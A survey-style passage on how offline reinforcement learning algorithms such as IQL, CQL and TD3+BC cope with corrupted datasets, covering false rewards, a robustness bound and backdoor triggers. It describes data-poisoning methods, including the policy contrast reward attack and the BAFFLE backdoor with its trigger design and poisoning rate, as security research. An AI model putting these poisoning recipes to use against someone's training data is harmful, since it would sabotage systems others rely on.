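CQL's scores are much less stable. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) retested it in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, using the full medium-replay datasets and training for one million steps instead of three million. With random noise in the actions, CQL scored 1.8 on Walker2D, compared with 62.7 in the earlier study, but 43.9 on HalfCheetah, compared with 19.9. Its average lead over BC across corrupted states, actions and rewards shrank from about 20 points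 to about 4. The shorter training may explain some of these differences, but CQL's ranking depends on more than the corruption.

Xu and colleagues focused mainly on small datasets. They kept only a tenth of the medium-replay episodes, which left about 28,000 records for Walker2D. They also used kitchen tasks, and 1 per cent of the expert data for three tasks with a robotic hand. This time they computed the adversarial changes with IQL's value functions instead of EDAC's. Across all these tasks, CQL averaged only 3.0 under adversarial corruption, compared with 25.5 for BC and 30.1 for Robust IQL, a version of IQL modified to withstand corruption. The Decision Transformer did better than all three. It is unclear how much of CQL's failure is due to the corruption and how much to the small datasets.

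The same experiments confirm how vulnerable BC is to false actions. Adversarial actions cut its average score by 84 per cent to 6.3, while with false rewards it averaged 38.9, effectively its clean score.

He, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* that corrupted data can damage a policy in ways these scores can miss. They trained IQL on Hopper data and measured the kurtosis of its policy, which indicates how much probability lies on extreme actions. The kurtosis was about 0.3 with clean data and much higher with corrupted data. Extreme actions hardly affect the score in a standard test, because the policy always takes its most probable action. They matter if the policy later explores by sampling actions at random, as it does when training continues online.

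### Newer learners and benchmarks

Newer learners have mostly been tested on a different kind of bad data. *Drift Q-Learning* (Houssaini, Danesh and colleagues, 2026) introduces DriftQL, which combines value maximisation with imitation, as TD3+BC does. For each state, its policy network generates several candidate actions. Training pulls each candidate towards the recorded action and favours those with a high Q-value. It also pushes the candidates away from one another, which keeps the network from settling on a single action too early.

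DriftQL was compared with other learners on two tasks from OGBench, a newer benchmark of maze and manipulation problems. During data collection, 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the actions were replaced with random ones. DriftQL had the highest success rate at every level when moving a cube with a robot arm. In a large maze, ReBRAC, a refined version of TD3+BC, did better than DriftQL at 20 and 30 per cent but worse at 40 per cent.

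These results don't contradict the poor scores of value-maximising learners in the 2023 benchmark, because the new tests use accurate records of random actions that the robot performed. Such data can even help a learner that estimates values, since they show the results of more actions.

Imitation is at a disadvantage when the behaviour is bad but the records are accurate. *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares BC and IQL on data from increasingly noisy behaviour policies. With little or moderate noise in fairly simple tasks, both learners roughly match the behaviour policy. When the policy is very noisy, BC still copies its poor actions, while IQL filters many of them out and outperforms the behaviour policy.

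Some large tests of robustness leave out corrupted training data. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) evaluated online, offline and safety-constrained algorithms under 273 kinds of disturbance, including sensor noise, delayed actions and changes in friction. They applied the disturbances only after training and freezing each policy. The comparison includes the standard learners IQL and TD3+BC, but the results don't show how either would perform after training on false records.

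RORL was the strongest robust offline method in Chen and colleagues' comparison. It trains its policy and value estimates to change little when the observed state changes slightly. RORL had earlier failed on Xu and colleagues' tasks when they trained it on data with false states, actions and rewards.

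## Why does weighted imitation withstand corruption better than value maximisation?

Two parts of IQL could explain its high scores on corrupted data. It learns values only from recorded actions, and it trains its policy by weighted imitation. Yang and colleagues tested these parts separately on Hopper and Walker2D. They corrupted each of the four fields in an independently chosen random 10 per cent of records, so about 34 per cent had at least one false entry.

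| Variant | Value learning | Policy training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, τ = 0.7 | Standard | Weighted imitation | Best of the four |
| IQL, τ = 0.5 | V is the plain average over recorded actions | Weighted imitation | Somewhat worse |
| No expectile loss | Q only, with target r + γQ(s′, π(s′)) | Weighted imitation | Somewhat worse |
| Q-maximising | Same as standard IQL | Maximise Q(s, π(s)) | Nearly zero, well below BC |

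In IQL the policy does not affect value learning, so the Q-maximising variant learns its values the same way as standard IQL. Its collapse must therefore come from how the policy uses those values. The variant without the expectile loss supports this explanation. Its value targets use the policy's own action, which the data may not contain, but it still imitates recorded actions and loses much less performance.

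However, the Q-maximising policy had no imitation term or penalty to keep it near the data. Such a policy might well fail on clean data too, as Fujimoto and colleagues' standard learner did when trained on a million clean expert records. Yang and colleagues found that CQL, which maximises Q but penalises unrecorded actions, nearly matched IQL when they corrupted all four fields together. The ablation therefore shows that unrestrained maximisation fails on corrupted data, but not that weighted imitation is the only restraint that works.

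### Why maximisation finds the errors

A learned Q-function overestimates the value of some actions and underestimates others. A policy that maximises Q moves towards the overestimated actions, and the largest overestimates usually occur where data are sparse. Weighted imitation can only change how much each recorded action counts.

In an invented example, the data for one state contain torques of −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, all equally good in reality. False rewards have changed the learned values to Q = 10 + 2a, where a is the torque, and the network extends this slope to the torque limits at −1 and 1. The table shows the torque that each type of policy training would produce with this slope and with one ten times as steep.

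| Policy training | Slope of 2 | Slope of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| BC | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted imitation (τ = 0.7, β = 3, weights capped at 100) | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| TD3+BC | 0.25 | 1 |
| Maximisation alone | 1 | 1 |

Weighted imitation produces a weighted average of the recorded torques, so it cannot exceed 0.2 however steep the false slope. Maximisation pushes the torque to its limit even when the slope is slight. TD3+BC stays close to the data while the error is small, but a large enough error outweighs its imitation term.

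Many maximising learners also have a feedback loop, because the policy's action helps set the next targets for Q. *BRAC+* (2021) proves that, under mild assumptions, each round of policy improvement raises the policy's estimated value. It argues that the estimates can then grow without limit unless the learner penalises steep slopes in Q. Kumar and colleagues saw a related effect on clean expert data for Hopper. A method that only constrained the policy to stay near the data got worse with further training, while CQL did not. Yang and colleagues' Q-maximising variant collapsed even though it had no such loop, so overestimated actions can ruin a policy without this feedback.

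### The cost of staying near the data

On clean data, the same restraint can be a disadvantage. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) compared ways of deriving a policy from a learned value function. Maximising Q with an added imitation term matched or beat weighted imitation in 15 of 16 settings. With IQL's values, it scored 81 against weighted imitation's 73 on Walker2D, and 52 against 53 on Hopper. On a walking task with highly varied exploratory data, it scored 191 against 99.

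Park and colleagues attribute part of this gap to the limit on actions in the example above. Weighted imitation always stays within the range of recorded actions, while maximisation can follow Q a little beyond it. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) describes the same trade-off in IQL, whose policy gives almost no probability to unrecorded actions. This lowers the risk of a bad choice but wastes information when Q is accurate. Corruption makes Q less accurate, which favours weighted imitation.

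Weighted imitation has its own weakness, because its exponential weights can let a few records dominate. In an example from Park and colleagues, a record with weight e^10 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight e^2. In their maze task, strong weighting made the policy overfit a small dataset. An attacker who can inflate the advantage of a few records could exploit this, although IQL's cap of 100 limits the effect.

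Training a policy to maximise IQL's values, learned from corrupted data, with an added imitation term would settle the question. Yang and colleagues did not include this variant in their ablation, and Park and colleagues did not corrupt their data. Results from Houssaini and colleagues suggest that the strength of the imitation term would matter. In a large maze with uncorrupted data, DriftQL collapsed late in training when the term was too weak, but did almost as well as usual when it was slightly too strong.

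### A bound on the damage

Yang and colleagues also proved an upper limit on how much return IQL can lose to corruption. Let π_clean and π_corrupt be the policies that IQL learns from clean and corrupted data. Each one imitates an ideal policy, e_clean or e_corrupt, which is the behaviour policy in that dataset reweighted by exp(β · advantage). J(π) is the expected discounted return of a policy, R is the largest possible absolute reward and N is the number of records. With β = 1, their Theorem 3 states that

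J(π_clean) − J(π_corrupt) ≤ R/(1 − γ)² · [√(2M) · (√ε₁ + √ε₂) + 2√(Mζ/N)]

The two *imitation errors*, ε₁ and ε₂, measure how far the learned policies are from their ideals on clean and corrupted data. They normally shrink as the dataset grows.

The total corruption ζ is the sum of 2ζᵢ + log ζ′ᵢ over all records. For record i, ζᵢ is the most that corruption can change the reward plus the value of the next state, and ζ′ᵢ is the largest factor by which corruption changes the frequency of any action in that record's state. An untouched record has ζᵢ = 0 and ζ′ᵢ = 1, so it adds nothing to ζ.

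M measures coverage as the largest ratio of how often an ideal policy reaches a state-action pair to how often the matching dataset contains that pair. If M is 5, the policy reaches no pair more than five times as often as the data contain it.

The proof starts by splitting the loss into three parts:

J(π_clean) − J(π_corrupt) = [J(π_clean) − J(e_clean)] + [J(e_clean) − J(e_corrupt)] + [J(e_corrupt) − J(π_corrupt)]

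The outer brackets are the losses from imperfect imitation and give the ε₁ and ε₂ terms. The middle bracket is the loss from corruption.

To bound the middle bracket, Yang and colleagues use the *performance difference lemma*. This standard result expresses the difference between two policies' returns as the average advantage of one policy's actions under the other's values, divided by 1 − γ. No Q-value can exceed R/(1 − γ), so

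J(e_clean) − J(e_corrupt) ≤ R/(1 − γ)² · E[Σ |e_corrupt(a | s) − e_clean(a | s)|]

where the sum runs over actions and E averages over the states that e_corrupt visits. The loss is therefore small if the two ideal policies choose similar actions.

*Pinsker's inequality* then bounds the sum of differences by √(2 · KL), where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(e_corrupt/e_clean) over the actions that e_corrupt takes. The logarithm is useful because IQL's weights are exponential. Corruption can change an action's weighted frequency by at most a factor of ζ′ᵢ · exp(βζᵢ), and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 can multiply that change by at most the same factor. The ratio is therefore at most ζ′ᵢ² · exp(2βζᵢ), and its logarithm is at most 2 log ζ′ᵢ + 2βζᵢ.

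The last step uses coverage to move from an average over the states that e_corrupt visits to an average over records, since ζ is a sum over records. The policy visits no pair more than M times as often as the data contain it, so the first average is at most M times the second. This gives the term 2√(Mζ/N). Yang and colleagues get the same result by applying coverage before bounding the logarithm, but the order here is safer because the logarithm is negative for some actions.

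The factor exp(2βζᵢ) shows why weighted imitation changes gradually in response to false values. With β = 3, an error of 0.1 in an action's value can change the ratio by a factor of at most e^0.6, or about 1.8. A maximising policy can switch actions completely after an error of the same size. If two actions have values of 1.00 and 0.95, raising the lower value by 0.1 takes that action's probability from 0 to 1, and the logarithm of the ratio has no upper limit. At the other extreme, β = 0 gives BC, and ζᵢ disappears from the bound.

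### Where the bound stops helping

The theorem sets an upper limit on IQL's loss but no lower limit on the loss of a maximising learner. It therefore helps explain why IQL is robust, but doesn't prove that IQL is more robust than a maximising learner.

It also assumes that IQL has already found the true optimal value function. In practice, false rewards and next states distort the learned values. Kostrikov and colleagues proved that IQL recovers the best values available in clean data only as τ approaches 1, but the benchmark uses τ = 0.7. Yang and colleagues' argument for corrupted data relies on unlimited data and on value equations that contain the true rewards and transitions. With a more robust loss, they allow large errors in the targets, but only if the errors average zero, and an attacker has no reason to choose errors that do.

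The theorem also makes the strong assumption that the corrupted dataset covers, in reasonable proportion, every state-action pair that its own ideal policy would visit. When joint angles and torques are continuous, a finite dataset contains only isolated points, so M is infinite if the definition is taken literally. The theorem therefore fits a task with finitely many states and actions much better than it fits Walker2D.

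More data shrinks the corruption term only if ζ grows more slowly than N, which it does not do at a fixed poisoning rate. If an attacker changes 5 per cent of the rewards by one point each, ζ/N is 0.1 whether the dataset has a thousand records or a million. If each altered record adds a bounded amount to ζ, the bound on the loss is proportional to the square root of the poisoning rate, so reducing the rate by a factor of 100 reduces the bound by only a factor of 10.

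The constants are also large. With γ = 0.99, the corruption term is 20,000R · √(Mζ/N), while the discounted return cannot exceed 100R. The bound is therefore informative only if Mζ/N is below 0.000025. Even with perfect coverage (M = 1), the attack on 5 per cent of the rewards makes Mζ/N 4,000 times this limit.

Finally, J measures the return in the normal task, where triggered states do not occur. A policy's behaviour in those states does not affect J, so even a very small bound would not rule out a backdoor.

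### Why false next states are the exception

In the main benchmark, IQL was much more robust to corrupted states, actions and rewards than to corrupted next states. A corrupted reward directly changes the reward for one step, whereas a corrupted next state s′ replaces V(s′), the estimate of all later rewards. V(s′) is then extrapolated and can be extreme.

Yang and colleagues examined the targets r + γV(s′) after three million training steps on Hopper and Walker2D. False next states made the distribution of these targets *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values were far more common than in a normal distribution. False rewards had little effect on its shape. A separate study by He and colleagues also found that false next states are the main cause of heavy tails in the targets.

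The squared error in IQL's loss for Q makes these extremes especially harmful, because an error of 1,000 adds as much to the loss as 10,000 errors of 10. If nine records of similar actions have a target of 200 and a tenth record has a target of −1,800, the best fit under squared error is 0, which is wrong for all ten.

Another feature of IQL's software makes this worse. The software trains two Q-networks and uses the lower of their two estimates when it updates V and the policy. This normally helps because the estimates tend to differ more for corrupted records, so using the lower one reduces those records' advantages and therefore their weight in the imitation step. When Yang and colleagues removed the second network, IQL did notably worse under most kinds of corruption, but better when the next states were false.

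Taking the minimum of the two Q-networks' estimates always pushes the result down. Heavy-tailed targets make the two networks disagree widely, so the lower estimate can be far too low. V learns from that estimate, V(s′) then enters the next targets for Q, and the minimum lowers the result again. On Hopper, Yang and colleagues saw the values fall without limit.

A rough calculation shows that this needs little disagreement. If two estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the lower one is on average 0.56σ below the true value. Suppose the value V is already negative and σ is a fixed share of its size. If we ignore rewards and the upward pull of the expectile loss, each update multiplies V by 0.99 × (1 + 0.56σ/|V|), so V grows more negative each time if σ is more than about 1.8 per cent of |V|.

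This does not fully explain why IQL falls far below BC on Hopper, since IQL's policy also imitates recorded actions, even when its weights are meaningless. One likely reason is that the weights can become so uneven that the policy learns from only a few arbitrary records. With β = 3, a record with an advantage of −5 has a weight of about 0.0000003, and so practically no influence. Medium-replay data contain many poor actions, so a policy that copies an arbitrary selection of them may not learn to hop. IQL withstood false next states much better on medium-expert data, where even an arbitrary selection would consist mostly of competent actions.

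### Other explanations for the results

Xu and Chen suggest that IQL still loses performance because corrupted data lead its value network to a *sharp minimum*, where small changes to the network's weights raise the training loss steeply. To avoid this, they trained the network with an optimiser that first shifts the weights in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then uses the gradient at that point to update the original weights. IQL's average rose from 34.5 to 44.4 under random corruption and from 22.5 to 36.0 under adversarial corruption.

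They left the rest of IQL unchanged, including the imitation step, so the quality of the value estimates clearly matters too. In a test with Robust IQL on HalfCheetah, applying the same optimiser to V alone helped, while applying it to the policy alone hurt. This fits the view that value learning is the more fragile part. The evidence for sharp minima themselves is weaker, because Xu and Chen chose the size of the shift separately for each robot and type of corruption, and supported the idea mainly with a plot of one pair of policies. They also did not test false next states.

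The Decision Transformer learns by imitation and has no value function. Xu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the original benchmark, credit its robustness to supervised training and its use of sequences. In Yang and colleagues' tests with random false states, it averaged 51.1, compared with 33.5 for IQL and 21.5 for BC. Supervised training cannot fully explain this result, because BC uses it too. The transformer also sees earlier states, which can compensate for a false one, and it uses returns to distinguish good episodes from bad. With random false actions, however, it averaged only 20.7, compared with 63.3 for IQL.

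Value maximisation can also do well if the corruption leaves the value estimates useful. When the data contained the same random false actions but uncorrupted rewards and next states, EDAC scored higher than any of these three imitation-based learners.

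## When does pessimism protect a learner from false rewards?

A learner that maximises value often still works when all the recorded rewards are false, even though it depends on them. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 policies, many on meaningless or reversed rewards. Some of the policies trained on false rewards scored higher than policies trained on the true ones.

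A year later, in *Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024) made similar learners perform considerably worse by changing only the rewards, with a much smaller total change. The two results are compatible because pessimism keeps a learner close to the recorded behaviour, which helps only if that behaviour is good.

### Good scores from wrong rewards

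Li and colleagues altered the rewards in a dataset by setting them all to zero, replacing each with a random number between 0 and 1, or reversing their signs. They tested IQL, CQL, the Decision Transformer and two provably pessimistic learners, ATAC and PSPI. The last two train the policy against a value network that gives it the lowest value plausibly consistent with the data.

The table gives normalised scores for true / zero / random / reversed rewards, averaged over ten seeds.

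| Dataset | BC | ATAC | IQL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 / 94.0 / 92.3 / 91.5 | 57.4 / 53.1 / 59.0 / 63.0 | 85.0 / 55.0 / 36.9 / 89.0 |
| Walker2D, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 / 76.6 / 76.8 / 72.7 | 78.4 / 62.8 / 72.0 / 53.3 | 81.4 / 2.0 / 1.2 / 14.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 / 65.7 / 77.2 / 48.1 | 61.0 / 16.5 / 1.5 / 3.5 | 79.7 / 1.9 / 7.6 / 5.8 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.2 | 51.2 / 43.1 / 43.0 / 41.4 | 50.0 / 39.3 / 42.3 / 34.7 | 57.2 / 43.2 / 43.5 / 42.7 |
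| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 / 46.4 / 44.9 / 41.0 | 94.8 / 56.5 / 70.8 / 37.9 | 75.2 / 81.2 / 69.6 / 42.4 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 92.9 | 94.0 / 92.4 / 92.4 / 93.1 | 96.8 / 92.9 / 92.9 / 89.3 | 92.3 / 93.9 / 93.7 / 94.0 |

On the medium Hopper data, ATAC did better with each kind of wrong reward than with the true rewards. With zero rewards, its policy kept the hopper upright for almost all of the 1,000 steps, although the average episode in the data lasted 457. On the expert HalfCheetah data, none of these three learners lost more than 8 points when trained with wrong rewards.

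### How the data can make up for the rewards

Li and colleagues explain the effect with a small grid world in which an agent must reach a key without touching lava. Recording stopped when the agent touched lava, but an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely, so the longest episodes were the successful ones. They call this pattern *length bias*. A pessimistic learner assumes the worst about anything missing from the data, including what happens after a recording stops. It therefore prefers routes that continue for a long time in the data, and it reached the key with all three wrong rewards. BC failed because it copied the bad routes along with the good ones. The medium Hopper data have the same bias because an episode ends when the robot falls, and an episode's score is almost proportional to its length.

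Li and colleagues proved that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves this problem:

maximise J̃(π), subject to D(π) = 0

J̃(π) is the policy's expected discounted return under the recorded rewards, whether those rewards are true or false. D(π) is the expected discounted number of steps the policy spends in state-action pairs that the data do not cover. "Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning" uses the term *survival instinct* for the tendency to keep D(π) small.

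The proof uses the set of all reward functions that match the recorded rewards on the data but may be very low elsewhere. A pessimistic learner has to do reasonably well under each of them. One of them gives a large negative reward for every step outside the data, so a policy that often takes such steps would do badly under it.

The constraint differs from imitation because it applies to the whole future trajectory. Behavior cloning can choose a recorded action at every step and still reach a state where the recording stopped.

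Staying within the data leads to a good policy only if the data have a *positive bias*. Data have this bias if, for every false reward function in some class, any policy that nearly solves the problem above with that function also has a nearly optimal true return. Data from an optimal policy are the extreme case, because only that policy satisfies the constraint, so the rewards don't affect the result. A pessimistic learner can therefore succeed with either correct rewards or positively biased data. The proofs cover ATAC, PSPI and several other learners, but not CQL, IQL or TD3+BC.

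### Where the protection fails

HalfCheetah has no length bias because every episode lasts 1,000 steps. On its medium data, wrong rewards bring ATAC and CQL down to about the level of BC, and reversed rewards bring IQL somewhat lower. The failure is mild because the learners lose the gains from the true rewards but still copy a competent policy.

The medium-expert data come from an expert and a partly trained policy, both of which can run indefinitely without leaving the data. With reversed rewards, ATAC, PSPI and CQL score between 41 and 43, and IQL scores 37.9. The average score in the medium dataset is 40.7, so all four seem to have learned the worse of the two recorded policies. BC scores 67.9. The Decision Transformer's score barely changes, from 78.8 with true rewards to 78.3 with reversed ones, possibly because it does not explicitly maximise returns.

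On the more varied medium-replay data, the protection is weaker still. On Hopper, ATAC's score drops from 101.5 to 48.1 when the rewards are reversed. Greater variety normally helps an offline learner, but it also means that more bad policies can score well under false rewards.

CQL and IQL may have scored near zero on some Hopper and Walker2D datasets because of missing records rather than wrong rewards. Before training on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues removed the records in which the robot falls. With the true rewards but without these records, CQL scored 2.1 on the medium Walker2D data, practically the same as with zero rewards, and IQL scored 39.3, lower than with any of the wrong rewards. Li and colleagues suggest that value learning becomes less stable without records that mark the end of an episode. HalfCheetah has no such records to remove, so it is the fairer test of these two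 learners.

Removing the falls from the data also makes reversed rewards less dangerous. Suppose a hopping robot normally earns 3 points per step. With the rewards reversed and γ = 0.99, hopping forever is worth −300, while falling ends the episode and avoids nearly all of that loss. A learner whose data contain falls has good evidence that falling gives a higher return. Once the falls are removed, falling is an outcome the data don't cover, and the software for ATAC and PSPI allows value estimates of −600 or lower there, so pessimism can make falling look worse than hopping. Training on the original dataset would not give this protection.

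Li and colleagues also tuned each learner's pessimism separately for every dataset and type of reward, using scores from the real task. For ATAC on the medium Walker2D data, the best coefficient with reversed rewards was a hundredth of the best with true rewards. A victim who doesn't know the rewards are false cannot tune the learner this way, so an ordinary user would probably get lower scores than the published ones.

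The effect also appeared in Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks. In a task where the arm has to insert a peg into a hole, ATAC succeeded in 82 per cent of attempts with true rewards and in 83 to 92 per cent with wrong ones, compared with 58 per cent for BC. IQL fell from 60 to 11 per cent with reversed rewards. The bias here arose partly because Li and colleagues changed the task to end each episode as soon as the arm succeeded. In the original version every episode lasts 500 steps, and the data generally have no positive bias.

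### An attack on the choice between recorded policies

Xu, Gumaste and Singh start from almost the same description of a learner. They assume that it finds a policy within δ of the best one the data support, as judged by the recorded rewards. To make such a learner choose a policy with a true return below some value V, the attacker needs one supported policy π₁ below V that satisfies

Ĵ(π₁) > Ĵ(π₂) + δ

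for every supported policy π₂ with a true return of V or more. Ĵ is the return under the altered rewards. Both π₁ and π₂ are in the data, so a learner can choose either without taking an unfamiliar action. The pessimistic constraint excludes neither of them, and the altered rewards decide between them.

The *policy contrast attack* raises the rewards of recorded actions that resemble a bad policy's choices and lowers those of actions that resemble good policies' choices. Either change is much weaker alone. If the attacker only discredits some good policies, the learner may find another good one, and if the attacker only promotes a bad policy, training may still settle on a good one. The attacker needs access to the whole dataset but doesn't have to know which learner the victim uses. In the experiments, the attacker and victim always used different learners.

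The attack had the same budget as reversing a random 30 per cent of the rewards. No single reward could change by more than twice the largest absolute reward in the data. This budget limits the total change and not the number of altered records, so it isn't the same as a poisoning rate of 30 per cent. Xu, Gumaste and Singh report these normalised scores, averaged over five runs:

| Dataset | Learner | Clean | Random 30% reversed | Policy contrast | All reversed |
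|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | TD3+BC | 91.0 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 13.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | TD3+BC | 105.9 | 99.8 | 82.1 | 16.9 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | IQL | 44.3 | 43.5 | 37.8 | 1.1 |
| Walker2D, medium-replay | IQL | 80.2 | 78.7 | 31.9 | −0.2 |
| Walker2D, medium | CQL | 81.8 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 67.7 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | CQL | 85.2 | 25.1 | 30.3 | 0.7 |

Over the six tests, the attack lowers the total score by 32 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for random reversal. The loss is smallest on the medium dataset for Walker2D, the only dataset from a single policy. Even when every reward in that dataset is reversed, the survival instinct keeps CQL's score at 67.7, about the same as BC in Li and colleagues' experiments.

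Other false rewards can do more damage than the policy contrast attack. On the medium-replay data for HalfCheetah, an older attack that promotes an arbitrary policy reduced IQL's score to 1.7. This may be because an arbitrary bad policy resembled one of the poor early attempts in these data. On Hopper, random reversal did slightly more damage than the policy contrast attack.

Later work on false rewards has extended to other settings. A 2025 survey, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, still presents the policy contrast attack as the one that directly alters rewards in static datasets. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies datasets that record people's preferences between alternatives instead of numerical rewards.

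Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, study online learners in tasks where rewards and transitions are linear functions of a fixed set of features. Their test is whether an attacker can make a target policy the best by a positive margin without changing the rewards for that policy's own actions. If not, forcing the policy on a standard learner requires a total change in rewards that grows in proportion to the number of episodes. Some tasks therefore take large reward changes to attack even when the learner has no defence. In Ma and colleagues' table-based setting, the attacker could force any target policy because it could set each reward separately. Shared features remove some of that freedom. Nobody has yet extended the margin test to fixed datasets.

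### Random errors and structured errors

Random errors mostly preserve the ranking of the recorded policies. If an attacker reverses the sign of a random share p of the rewards, every policy's average reward is multiplied by 1 − 2p. This shrinks the differences between policies but doesn't change their ranking until p passes one half. Xu, Gumaste and Singh found that learners usually coped with random reversal of less than 50 per cent of the rewards.

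In a hypothetical dataset, half the records come from a policy that earns 1 point per step and half from one that earns 0.3. Reversing the sign of 30 per cent of the rewards at random lowers the averages to 0.4 and 0.12, so the better policy stays ahead. This changes the rewards by an average of 0.39 points per record. An attacker who makes the same total change, but only to the better policy's records, can lower each of their rewards by 0.78, to 0.22, which makes the worse policy look better. Neither policy has become less common in the data, so pessimism does not correct the false ranking.

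Replacing rewards with random numbers is an even weaker attack. If a share p of the rewards is replaced, and the random numbers have the same average for both policies, the difference between the policies is multiplied by 1 − p, so it shrinks but never changes sign. When all the rewards are random or zero, the policies tie, and the learner chooses the one whose behaviour is more familiar.

This reasoning assumes episodes of equal length and enough data for the noise to average out. If episodes can end early and rewards are negative on average, a policy can get a higher return by ending them sooner. A neural network may also fail to average out large errors, as EDAC's low score with random rewards showed. CQL's collapse under random reversal on Hopper may have similar causes.

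Some rewards also matter far more than others. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) describes a way to choose which records to label with rewards when labels are expensive. With CQL and TD3+BC, on a maze and on HalfCheetah, the method needed 4.4 to 13.7 times fewer labels than choosing records uniformly. This makes it plausible that an attacker could also do a lot of damage by changing a few well-chosen rewards.

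### What this means for the learners and their data

How well CQL withstands false rewards depends more on the quality of the recorded behaviour than on its pessimistic penalty. On medium HalfCheetah data, the penalty kept CQL's performance level with BC's even when the rewards were reversed. Medium-expert data contains many actions from both the medium and the expert policy, so the penalty does not distinguish between the two policies.

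IQL has no explicit pessimism, but its weighted imitation keeps it near the recorded actions in much the same way. It also shares pessimism's limitation, since it can give the most weight to the worst recorded behaviour. On the medium-replay data for Walker2D, the policy contrast attack reduced IQL's score by 60 per cent. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) reports that labels of zero reward hurt IQL and CQL much more than BPPO, which gives more weight to actions with above-average returns. The paper attributes this to errors accumulating in IQL and CQL because they compute each value from later ones.

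TD3+BC lost a moderate 16 and 22 per cent to the policy contrast attack, but its result with fully reversed rewards is more worrying. On the medium-expert data for HalfCheetah it scored 13.1, far below the worse of the two recorded policies, which scored roughly 41. The learners that Li and colleagues tested stayed near 41. TD3+BC's imitation term was apparently too weak to keep the policy close to either kind of recorded behaviour once the value estimates were consistently wrong. TD3+BC doesn't lower its value estimates for unfamiliar actions, and according to the work on reward labelling, it doesn't meet the formal condition for pessimism.

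These comparisons are rough, because the main attack experiments used only one learner per dataset. In the one direct comparison, Xu, Gumaste and Singh trained TD3+BC, CQL, ReBRAC and AWAC on the same poisoned Hopper medium-expert data. AWAC, which uses weighted imitation, did much better than the others. Weighted imitation also has an advantage under other kinds of corruption, but this comparison used only one dataset and did not include IQL.

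The choice of dataset has a clearer effect. If all the recorded behaviour is of similar quality and the learner stays close to it, false rewards can do little more than remove the improvement that true rewards would have brought. With data of mixed quality, both true and false rewards can change the result more. On the medium-expert data for HalfCheetah, IQL scores 27 points above BC with true rewards and 30 points below it with reversed ones.

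Researchers now use wrong rewards to test whether a dataset's rewards affect how well a learner performs. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies Li and colleagues' three changes to the rewards and rejects a dataset as a test of reward learning if the scores stay high. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Meta-World datasets because learners fail on them when the rewards are random or constant. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares IQL's scores under true rewards with its scores under zero rewards, and notes that learners largely ignore rewards when all the data come from experts.

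A defender could use the same check to find datasets on which wrong rewards make little difference. Reversing the sign of every reward is the most informative version, because an ideal pessimistic learner would then choose the worst policy that the data support, and no other change to the rewards could make it do worse. The defender needs a trusted copy of the rewards and a safe way to test the resulting policy.

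A dataset that passes the test is safe only from false rewards. Li and colleagues warn that a dataset's bias may conflict with what the user wants, and then even correct rewards will not produce the right behaviour. An attacker who can add or remove whole episodes could create such a bias, and a more pessimistic learner would follow it more closely.

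## Which learners can be given a hidden trigger?

A backdoored policy could pass every test described so far, because none of them includes a trigger. Gong and colleagues made the widest comparison of learners under triggers, using their attack BAFFLE, which they presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. They poisoned four datasets, trained nine learners on each, and measured every policy's average return over 100 episodes with and without the trigger.

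BAFFLE replaces 10 per cent of the records. Each poisoned record combines a triggered state with a harmful action and a reward higher than about three quarters of those in the clean records. The harmful actions come from a policy that Gong and colleagues trained on the same data to earn as little reward as possible. In the three robot tasks, the trigger sets three speed readings to fixed but ordinary values. In the fourth task, keeping a simulated car in its lane, the trigger is a white patch that covers less than 1 per cent of the camera image.

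The learners include BC, BCQ, CQL, IQL and TD3+BC, as well as AWAC, which uses weighted imitation. BEAR maximises value while keeping its actions statistically similar to the recorded ones. PLAS-P, like BCQ, chooses among actions that a generative network has learned from the data. Offline SAC also maximises value, but it was designed for online training and has no mechanism to keep its actions close to the recorded ones.

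Without the trigger, the poisoned policies earned on average 3.4 per cent less reward than policies trained on clean data, so a victim who tested one in normal conditions would probably notice nothing. The clearest exception was BEAR on Hopper, which lost about 35 per cent. Adding the poisoned records to the dataset, instead of replacing clean records with them, gave almost the same results.

A trigger can also disturb a policy trained on clean data, because it falsifies part of what the policy observes. Gong and colleagues tested this by showing the trigger to such policies. With one triggered step in every 20, they lost 3.3 per cent on average, compared with 27.4 per cent for the poisoned policies, so most of the damage comes from the poisoned training. The researchers describe no such test for triggers that stay visible for many steps in a row, when false speed readings might do more harm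 by themselves.

### Damage from a 20-step trigger

The next table shows the percentage of its return that each poisoned policy lost when the trigger appeared once per episode for 20 steps.

| Learner | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2D | Driving | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline SAC | 0.4 | 33.8 | 47.7 | 94.0 | 44.0 |
| CQL | 48.2 | 58.9 | 54.9 | 36.1 | 49.5 |
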